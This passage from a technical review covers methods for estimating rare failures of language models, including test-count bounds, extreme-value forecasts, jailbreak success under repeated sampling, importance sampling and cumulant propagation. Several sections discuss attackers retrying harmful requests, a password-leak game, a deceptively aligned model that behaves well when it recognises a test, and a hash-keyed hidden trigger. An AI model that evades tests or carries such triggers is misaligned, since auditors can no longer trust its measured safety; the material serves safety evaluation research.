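Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this factor was about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance in that model but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across all the models they compared, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

The same effect distorted the ranking of features by importance, which matters for a programme meant to sort features by relevance. Delisle and Tan measured importance by how much the loss rose when they deleted a feature. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when they retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed. For 50 features chosen at random, the number was about half that. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards,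 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred. This also cut the hidden error by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models.

The detail an autoencoder misses also depends on the text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on a single subject area explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones. Detail that looks negligible over general text may therefore be important in one subject, and it could start to matter if users change what they ask about.

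All these experiments used ordinary text or images and measured average performance or variance. They are good evidence against discarding components merely because they are small, but they do not provide the sensitivity bound K, since none included a search for the most harmful disturbance of a given size.

### Results by late 2026

By late 2026, this programme had not produced a proven ε for a trained language model, in either the probabilistic or the strict form. Greenspan and colleagues planned to build a toy model for studying separation of scales where the answer is known, and a general tool for real networks that they hoped would improve on sparse autoencoders. They expected rigorous results in toy models and restricted settings first, and warned that the tool might need too much compute for the largest models and that guarantees might weaken outside idealised cases. Of the results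 they review, one of the closest to a working calculation removes the parts of an infinite-width kernel that cannot be learned from the available data, and predicts how average error falls with more data.

Haggi-Mani and Rish tested the classification on small networks. They generated sequences of 64 symbols from an alphabet of 16, drawing each symbol at random with probabilities that depend on the one before. They then trained six-layer networks, some with attention and some without, to fill in hidden symbols. A network without attention processes each position separately, so it cannot use a hidden symbol's neighbours. The researchers asked whether adding attention is relevant, meaning that it drives the network's internal states somewhere new, or irrelevant, meaning that its effect dies out with depth. In their linear approximation, each layer multiplies a small disturbance along a given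 direction by 1 + ν, and the direction is irrelevant if |1 + ν| < 1.

The effect of attention depended on the data. When correlations between symbols faded over about seven steps, attention lowered the loss and reorganised the internal states. When they faded over about one step, networks with and without attention reached the same loss and similar internal states. Even then, attention made disturbances die out faster, so it had a measurable effect without changing the loss. The approximation assumes that attention shifts the internal states only slightly, and Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge that this assumption fails in the long-correlation case, where attention mattered most.

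*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studied grokking, in which a network suddenly does well on new examples long after it has memorised its training set. The paper coarse-grained trained networks by merging 500 neurons into 250 blocks, measured two couplings before and after, and fitted a matrix T to the change across the networks. Both eigenvalues of T were larger than 1 in magnitude, so both directions were relevant and neither could safely be ignored.

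## What testing and extrapolation establish about rare failures

None of the theories described so far gives a dependable probability for a rare failure of a trained network. A developer can instead run the network on many random inputs and count the failures, which requires no theory of how the network works. But N tests reveal little about failures much rarer than one in N. Estimating a lower probability requires extrapolation, and every method of extrapolation assumes something about the inputs that the tests missed.

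### What a clean test run shows

Suppose that a network fails on a random input with probability p, and that a developer tests it on N independent inputs from the distribution D. The chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

If a network fails each test independently with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N tests is about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN = ln 20, or about 3. A developer who sees no failures in N tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% describes the procedure, in that a network with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of N tests.

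A million clean tests therefore put the failure rate at no more than 3 in a million. For a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean tests, which is as many queries as the chatbot answers in three days.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a small model trained to write a security-critical line of code. Two thousand runs typically produced no faulty line, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%. Estimating a rate takes even more runs than bounding it. If the failure rate is p, N runs produce about Np failures, and that count fluctuates by about √(Np), so an estimate within 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. For a rate of 10⁻⁹, that is 100 billion runs.

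The rule also assumes that the developer fixes N in advance. Someone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a run of any length without failures, even if the network never improves. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid whenever testing stops. It limits the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen, since developers can often fix or plan for the kinds they know.

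The method works like a bet against a proposed value u for the probability that a test reveals a new kind of failure. After each test, the bettor's capital is multiplied by 1 + λu if no new kind of failure appears and by 1 + λ(u − 1) if one does, where λ is the size of the bet. If the true probability is u or more, the bet is never favourable, so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If it does, the developer rejects u. With λ = 1 and no failures, this happens when (1 + u)^N = 20, so u is about 3/N, as in the rule of three. The full algorithm averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that early failures don't permanently loosen the bound. On records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter bounds than a standard method for estimating the chance of meeting a new species.

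The rule of three requires random draws from D but no causal theory of the network, because random selection connects the tested inputs with the untested ones. Stanovsky and colleagues hold that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a deep learning model will behave in future. Their objection applies when the questions are hand-picked, such as those for their talking toy, or when users' inputs come from a distribution other than D.

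### Why a bell curve misjudges the tail

A developer who has seen no failures may still have a score for how close each output came to one. Fitting a bell curve to these scores and reading the failure probability off its tail can give a badly wrong estimate, even when the curve fits the bulk of the scores very well.

The sum S of 100 independent exponential variables, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, has mean 100 and standard deviation 10. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives the probability that S exceeds 110, one standard deviation above the mean, to within a tenth of a percentage point. For the probability that S exceeds 150, five standard deviations above the mean, it gives about 0.3 in a million. The true probability is about 6 in a million, roughly 20 times higher.

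The central limit theorem, which says that such sums approach a bell curve, allows this because it limits the absolute error, not the relative error. The Berry–Esseen theorem, its standard quantitative form, limits the error in the probability of exceeding any threshold to about 0.475ρ/√n, where n is the number of variables in the sum and ρ is the average cubed distance of one variable from its mean, in units of the standard deviation cubed. For an exponential variable, ρ is 2.41. With n = 100 the bound is 0.11, roughly 400,000 times the probability that the bell curve assigns to the event.

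Large-deviation theory estimates the tail directly. Whenever S is at least 150, e^(tS) is at least e^(150t) for any positive t. It follows that, for any t between 0 and 1,

P(S ≥ 150) ≤ e^(−150t) · E[e^(tS)] = e^(−150t) · (1 − t)^(−100).

The bound is smallest at t = 1/3, where it is about 78 in a million. The probability that the average of n such variables exceeds a value a above 1 shrinks like e^(−nI(a)), with I(a) = a − 1 − ln a. For a = 1.5 this exponent is 0.0945 per variable, whereas the bell curve gives (a − 1)²/2 = 0.125. This gap is multiplied by n, so for a fixed a the bell curve's estimate gets worse as variables are added. With 1,000 variables, it underestimates the chance of an average above 1.5 by a factor of about 10¹³.

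Choosing t = 1/3 amounts to replacing each variable with one whose mean is 1.5, so that a total of 150 becomes ordinary. A refinement that accounts for the spread of totals around 150 in this altered distribution divides the bound by about 12.5, giving 6.3 in a million, close to the exact value of 5.9 in a million.

Angell and colleagues apply the same method, importance sampling, to language models. They sample answers from a model altered to give harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The altered model must produce every kind of harmful answer that the original does, because the estimate will miss any kind it almost never produces. *Amplify,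 Locate, Estimate* also makes failures more common first, by partly undoing the model's last stage of training, but then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extrapolates back to the original model.

The large-deviation formula applies to a sum of independent variables and requires the distribution of each one, including its tail. For a trained network, nobody knows these distributions, and the parts aren't independent. Means and variances aren't enough, because distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different tails.

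### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect that events nobody observed during development will become prominent in deployment. Extreme-value theory offers a way to forecast such events using only the highest scores in a test. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distribution. One, the Gumbel family, arises from tails that fall off roughly exponentially.

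Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to language models. For each test query they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This number is informative even if none of the sampled answers was bad. They converted it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and assumed that, for high scores, the fraction S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows

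ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer queries. The line relates the score ψ = −log(−log p), where p is a query's elicitation probability, to the log of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and a straight line means that it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000, and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

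Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which implies that the remaining forecasts were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A bell curve fitted to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a scoring rule that can penalise them more heavily.

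The extreme-value method did better still at forecasting how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor in the thousands for the bell curve. When the researchers estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling instead of computing the probability of one fixed answer, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest one would exceed 0.5.

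No experiment extrapolated beyond three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast requires a test set as large as the deployment. Going from a million test queries to a billion covers a similar ratio, but that forecast depends on a part of the tail that nobody has examined. The argument for the Gumbel family is only an analogy with the scaling laws of training. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when adversaries adapt.

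Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a rare kind of query can make the forecast wrong. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and a line fitted to that set would describe only the other queries. A deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten of the risky ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that this makes the forecast too low. They distinguish this error from those caused by the curvature of the tail, which can push the forecast either way, and by random noise, which usually makes it too high. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

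One remedy is to train the model so that its tail follows the line used for forecasting. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But training can make forecasts more accurate while making the model less safe. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

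### Repeated tries in one context

The average failure rate doesn't determine the risk from repeated attempts, and these are common, since many users regenerate answers and an attacker can ask the same thing thousands of times. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 10% of the time in 1% of contexts (a prompt together with the conversation before it) and never in the other 99%. Its average failure rate is 0.1%. The table compares it with a model that fails 0.1% of the time in every context.

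| Tries in one random context | Same rate everywhere | Failures in 1% of contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

If each of the 1,000 tries used a fresh random context, the risk would be 63% for both models. As with chatbot B earlier, an attacker who knows a bad context can succeed far more often than the rates in the table.

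Let P be the probability that a single answer is safe in a given context. P varies between contexts. If the tries are independent, k answers in that context are all safe with probability P^k, so the chance of at least one failure in a random context is

Π_k = 1 − E[P^k].

If P is the probability that one try in a given context produces no failure, and tries within a context are independent, then the chance of at least one failure in k tries is 1 − E[P^k], averaged over contexts. E[P^k] is never smaller than (E[P])^k, so for a given average rate, differences between contexts can only lower this chance. Computing it requires the whole distribution of P, and for large k the upper end matters most, because only the safest contexts are likely to produce no failures over many tries.

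Testing one answer per query shows almost nothing about how likely a model is to give rare harmful answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, between 0.3% and 17% of the requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, between 18% and 99.5% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Two models changed places in the safety ranking after about 1,000 answers per request.

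### Power laws and exponentials

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive what happens for large k. Write the highest value that P can approach as e^(−μ), and suppose that the fraction of contexts within a relative distance ε of it is cε^ν for small ε. For such a context P^k is about e^(−μk) · e^(−kε), and the density of ε is cν·ε^(ν−1). Integrating over ε gives

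1 − Π_k ≈ c · Γ(ν + 1) · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

If some contexts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the chance of surviving k tries falls as a power law, k^(−ν). If every context has a failure rate above some positive minimum, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For example, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is 1 in 1,001 if P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but about 4 in 100 million if P is spread evenly between 0 and 0.99. The concentrated model in the table has μ = 0, ν = 0 and c = 0.99, so its risk levels off at 1%.

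Halder and colleagues obtain the same two forms from a spin glass, the disordered magnet described earlier. In their model an answer is a string σ of symbols, each +1 or −1. The prompt fixes random strengths J_e that couple groups of symbols, the energy is H(σ) = −Σ J_e ∏ σ_i, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(−βH(σ)). When β is large, nearly all the probability lies in separate clusters of similar strings, and Halder and colleagues label some of the heaviest clusters unsafe. A manipulated prompt acts like a magnetic field that favours those clusters. The power law arises under a weak field, because some prompts remain almost perfectly safe, and the exponential arises under a strong field, because every prompt keeps some probability of an unsafe answer.

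The spin glass shows how one mechanism could produce both regimes. It is weak evidence about language models, because the law follows from the distribution of P whatever the mechanism, and the researchers chose which clusters to call unsafe. Their measurements of language models are more informative. The failure curves looked like power laws when the models were not manipulated. Under manipulation, a small Llama model's curve bent away from a power law, but a stronger GPT model's curve hardly did.

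Power laws of this kind had already puzzled researchers, because on any single prompt the chance that all k tries fail falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that the average of this chance over prompts follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of single-try success rates s behaves like s^(b−1) near zero. They confirmed the exponential fall on individual maths problems and harmful requests. One model complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of tries, and its average fell faster than any power law, as one would expect from the theorem.

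This makes forecasts possible. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a beta distribution, from a flexible family of distributions over values from 0 to 1, to the results of 100 tries per request. The fitted distribution predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Inserting the measured rates directly into the formula gave an error of 12 points, mostly because this method treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as one that can never succeed.

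*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the evidence for the exponential. In runs of up to 10,000 tries, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling. The exponential could come from the benchmark. With a finite list of prompts, the average is a sum of finitely many exponentials, and after enough tries the hardest prompt accounts for nearly all of it. When Biroli used larger subsets of the prompts, the exponential stage began later, as this explanation predicts. A bend in the curve therefore doesn't prove that every possible prompt has a minimum failure rate. A stronger attack would also make the bend appear after fewer tries, because it reaches the hardest prompt sooner.

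All these rates also depend on the judge used to label answers as harmful. A human check of Biroli's data found that only 14% of the answers flagged by one automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge.

### When a small probability survives a change of inputs

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in testing and q(x) its probability in use. If no input becomes more than M times likelier, so that q(x) ≤ M·p(x) for every x, then the failure rate in use is

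Σ q(x) ≤ M · Σ p(x),

where both sums run over the inputs on which the network fails. The failure rate grows at most M-fold. After N clean tests, the rule of three then gives a bound of 3M/N.

In some settings it is easy to find M, the largest factor by which any input becomes more likely in deployment than in testing. If a network is tested on equal numbers of X-rays from ten hospitals and then used at only one of them, M is 10, provided that the hospital's patients and machines stay the same. A million tests without a failure then limit the failure rate at that hospital to 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. A public chatbot usually has no useful M. A prompt with probability 10⁻³⁰ in testing becomes 10³⁰ times more likely when somebody types it, and M is infinite if somebody types a prompt that could not have occurred in testing.

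A small average difference between the testing and deployment distributions does not guarantee similar failure rates. Suppose that failing inputs rise from one in a billion in testing to one in a million in deployment, while all other inputs keep their relative frequencies. Failures become 1,000 times more common, but the KL divergence from the testing distribution, the measure used in PAC-Bayes bounds, is only about 0.000006. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a general version of this result for their forecasts. However small the KL divergence is, the gap between the two distributions' tails can be arbitrarily large at a large enough deployment.

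Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testers can reduce this problem by sampling from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) had a new model continue conversations from real traffic, then compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with those after release. Where a rate had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted it better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did in all four categories compared, and better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11. Where rates had barely changed, its predictions were worse more often than they were better. Such a simulation represents ordinary users well, but it can't include an attack that nobody has tried yet.

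### From a tiny probability to no failures at all

An attacker who always chooses the same input changes the distribution as much as possible. If there are K possible inputs and testing draws them all with equal probability, M is K for this attacker. A failure probability of at most ε in testing then means that any single input fails with probability at most Kε. For a network that always gives the same output on the same input, each input either fails or doesn't. If ε is below 1/K, the rare-event claim therefore becomes a worst-case claim that no input fails, because one failing input would make the failure probability at least 1/K. When testing draws some inputs more often than others, ε must instead be below the probability of the least likely input.

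Random testing is an inefficient way to show that a failure rate is below 1/K, where K is the number of possible inputs. By the rule of three, it takes more than 3K tests without a failure, while trying every input once takes only K. A network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to check.

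With that many inputs, a bound below 1/K has to come from a proof or from a calculation that uses the weights instead of samples. An estimate below 1/K isn't enough, because it could be too low and an attacker needs only one failing prompt. If a method put the failure probability at 10⁻¹⁰¹ but could be wrong by a factor of 100, as many as ten of the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts could still fail.

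## Estimating rare failures from the weights

A network's weights determine its output on every input, including inputs no tester has tried. Anyone with the weights could therefore, in principle, calculate a failure probability instead of measuring it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center first compared estimators for small language models, but all of these estimators still run the model on some inputs. They later found a method for random networks that uses only the weights.

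### A benchmark for rare outputs

Wu and Hilton designed a task on which they could check the answers. A small language model reads a random string of tokens and outputs the token with the highest score, or logit. An estimator predicts the probability that the model will output a given target token. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each of the eight input distributions drew tokens independently. One produced strings of hexadecimal digits, and another produced "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation.

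For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then gave each estimator a budget of about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs of the model. Plain sampling on that budget almost always returns zero. (At 10⁻⁹, even the "true" value comes from about four occurrences, so it could easily be off by half.)

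Two of the estimators use importance sampling, changing the distribution of inputs rather than the model. One adjusts the token distribution at each position separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's logit on average. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's logit is high. The walk can find cases where the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as when it appears only if the last two tokens match.

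The other two estimators use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to its activations or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part of any vector with the second part of any other, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. In the best case, where both parts contribute equally to the rare output, an event with probability 10⁻⁸ takes about 10,000 samples to detect instead of 100 million.

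### How the methods scored

If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
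| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average, and its random-walk version did better than its separate-positions version on the two larger models. The order varied between distributions. On strings of Spanish tokens, for example, quadratic logit decomposition beat the random-walk version for all three models. None of the methods was precise. An estimate that is 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low has a loss of 1.48.

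These scores also overstate the methods' accuracy. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula, ax^c + b, fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* argues that an auditor would not have those probabilities, and reruns the benchmark on the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

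The same paper tests a method that moves a population of activations towards the target in stages and multiplies the fractions that pass each stage. If one activation in ten passed each of eight stages, the estimate would be 10⁻⁸. This method had the least bias, and it had a lower squared error in the logarithm of the probability than quadratic logit decomposition at all three model sizes. Quadratic logit decomposition did better under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, because it mostly overestimated. The staged method also requires assuming a distribution for the activations, and some of its worst underestimates occurred because the assumed distribution had the wrong tails.

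Researchers have since applied sampling methods to larger models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimated how often a model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Their algorithm generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy those that seem likely to become harmful and drop others. It divides the probability weight of a copied answer among its copies, so the estimate is right on average even if the wrong answers are copied.

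With 1,024 samples per run on Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates for prompts from three categories of harm came within 14% to 26% of reference values from 10,000 samples. These failures were not very rare, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. On a small story-writing model, the reference probability of a toxic story was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. One version of the algorithm averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, but the spread between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability being estimated. The close agreement is partly luck, since the reference came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

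### Failures that nobody can find

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a specified string, but we can easily estimate that string's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

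This is why the Alignment Research Center remains interested in activation extrapolation even though it performed worse. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that the researchers skipped more advanced sampling methods for the same reason. They have in mind a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well whenever it recognises a test. An auditor might be unable to write an input that such a model mistakes for real use, but could define an input distribution broad enough to give every real situation some small probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action over that distribution.

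A low estimate would not rule out an attack. If the model's designer chose the specified hash by hashing a secret password, the probability that a long random input triggers the failure would still be about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but the designer would know an input that triggers it.

Quadratic logit decomposition is a modest start on estimating rare failures from the weights. Many more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, and they remained worse than importance sampling's. Wu and Hilton conclude that the remaining error comes from treating uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent. The method also models only the last layer's activations, and has to run the network to collect them.

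### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues replace the sampled activations with a calculation that follows the distribution of activations from the input through every layer. They studied networks with L hidden layers of n neurons each and no biases. Each input consists of n independent draws from the standard normal distribution. They aim to find a network's average output over these inputs from its weights.

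The method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, including covariances and higher-order cumulants that involve several neurons. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.

The next step is to multiply by the weight matrix W. If the activations have means μ_j and covariances Σ_jl, then preactivation i has mean Σ_j W_ij μ_j, and preactivations i and k have covariance

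Σ_j Σ_l W_ij W_kl Σ_jl.

A third-order cumulant takes three factors of W, and so on. This step is exact.

The activation function φ is harder, because the mean of φ(z) depends on the whole distribution of z. The method writes φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on), where t is the distance of z from its mean in standard deviations. The coefficient h_k is the average of φ's k-th derivative over a bell curve with the same mean and variance as z. The new mean is then

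E[φ(z)] = h₀ + κ₃h₃/6 + κ₄h₄/24 + …,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of z. The term h₀ is the answer for a bell curve, and the others correct for the departure from one. Similar sums give the new covariances and higher cumulants.

An exact calculation would need infinitely many cumulants, so the method keeps those up to a chosen order K and drops nearly all the rest. It repeats the matrix and activation steps for each layer, then returns the output means.

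### One neuron by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes a₁ = φ(x₁) and a₂ = φ(x₂), where φ is the ReLU, and a neuron in the second layer computes φ(2a₁ − a₂). We want that neuron's average output.

The ReLU of a standard normal number has mean 0.399, variance 0.341 and third cumulant 0.326. The preactivation z = 2a₁ − a₂ therefore has

- mean μ = 2(0.399) − 0.399 = 0.399
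- variance σ² = 4(0.341) + 0.341 = 1.704
- third cumulant κ₃ = 8(0.326) − 0.326 = 2.285.

Let α = μ/σ, which is 0.306 here. Write Φ(α) for the probability that a standard normal number is below α, and Φ′(α) for the height of the bell curve at α. These are 0.620 and 0.381. For a ReLU,

h₀ = μΦ(α) + σΦ′(α) = 0.744,

h₃ = −αΦ′(α)/σ² = −0.068.

Using only the mean and variance, we estimate an average output of 0.744. The third cumulant adds 2.285 × (−0.068)/6 = −0.026, which lowers the estimate to 0.718. The exact average, from integrating over x₁ and x₂, is 0.646.

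The estimate is poor because a sum of two ReLU activations is far from Gaussian. In a wide random layer, each preactivation is a sum of n small terms, and its third and fourth cumulants are typically only about 1/n, so the dropped terms are small too.

### When a neuron appears twice

The covariance between two activations also has a Hermite series. If the preactivations are jointly normal, it is

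Cov[φ(z_i), φ(z_j)] = Σ_k h_k(i) h_k(j) Cov[z_i, z_j]^k / k!,

with k running from 1 upwards. For two different neurons in a random layer, Cov[z_i, z_j] is about 1/√n, so each further power is much smaller than the last. With ReLU neurons of mean 0 and variance 1 and a covariance of 0.01, the k = 1 term is 0.0025 and the k = 2 term is 0.000008. Stopping after k = 1 loses about 0.3%.

When i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is the neuron's own variance, which is 1 at any width, so its powers don't shrink. The true variance of the activation is 0.341, but the k = 1 term gives only 0.25. For a neuron in the next layer with mean 0, the estimated standard deviation, and therefore the estimated average activation, would be about 14% too low at any width.

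Wu and colleagues avoid this by treating powers of an activation as separate quantities. They calculate the averages of φ(z) and φ(z)² directly, and the variance is E[φ²] − (E[φ])², with no series to cut short. The same idea handles higher orders. For instance, the third-order cumulant that involves neuron i twice and neuron j once equals

Cov[φ_i², φ_j] − 2E[φ_i] Cov[φ_i, φ_j],

in which only covariances between different neurons remain.

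When K is odd, the method also needs one summary number from order K + 1. For K = 1, this number is the sum of the layer's variances. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

### Accuracy and cost

For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is of order n⁻ᴷ as the width n grows. To reach that error, sampling needs about nᴷ inputs at n² operations each, or nᴷ⁺² operations. The fastest version of cumulant propagation stores the largest table of cumulants in compressed form and needs about nᴷ operations for K of 3 or more. When the allowed squared error is at most about 1/n², their theorem guarantees only a factor of n fewer operations than sampling, because a developer's error tolerance may fall between the errors for two values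 of K, and the developer then has to round K up.

These results describe growth rates, so they guarantee nothing at any particular width, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges. They also don't cover ReLU, because it is not a polynomial, although the researchers expect the proof to extend to it.

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. In shallow networks of width 256, the error fell roughly as predicted as K increased. With 2 hidden layers, the best versions matched the accuracy of sampling with about 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations. With 4 hidden layers, they needed 10 to 100 times fewer. With 8, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse.

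Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate with depth because each layer adds to the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling doesn't accumulate this error, since each sample passes through the real network. Cumulant propagation also often took longer to run, which the researchers attribute to unoptimised code.

### Rare events without samples

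To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and 4 hidden layers, counting the threshold as one of them. With K = 3, the method used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 sampled inputs.

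Sampling on that budget becomes useless for probabilities below 1/N, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million. It outperformed every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

Cumulant propagation beat two hybrid methods that relied on samples. The first used samples to measure the mean and variance before the threshold, then assumed a normal distribution. The second also measured the third cumulant and did better than the first. The advantage of cumulant propagation came from including the third cumulant and, in this case, from estimating it more accurately from the weights than the second hybrid did from samples.

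Like the fourth cumulant in the earlier finite-width example, the third has its largest relative effect in the tail. Suppose the threshold is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve gives a probability of 3.4 in a million. If the third cumulant is 0.05 (in units where the standard deviation is 1), its correction is

(0.05/6) × (4.5² − 1) × Φ′(4.5) = 2.6 in a million,

which raises the estimate by about 75%. Further out, higher cumulants matter more and more, so cutting them off at any fixed K eventually fails.

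### What kind of assurance this is

Cumulant propagation gives an estimate for one particular network, but the proof of its accuracy only covers the average error over random weights. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. An auditor can't tell from the theorem whether a particular network is one of them. The auditor could use sampling to check the estimate for a common output, but not for the rare outputs where the method is most useful.

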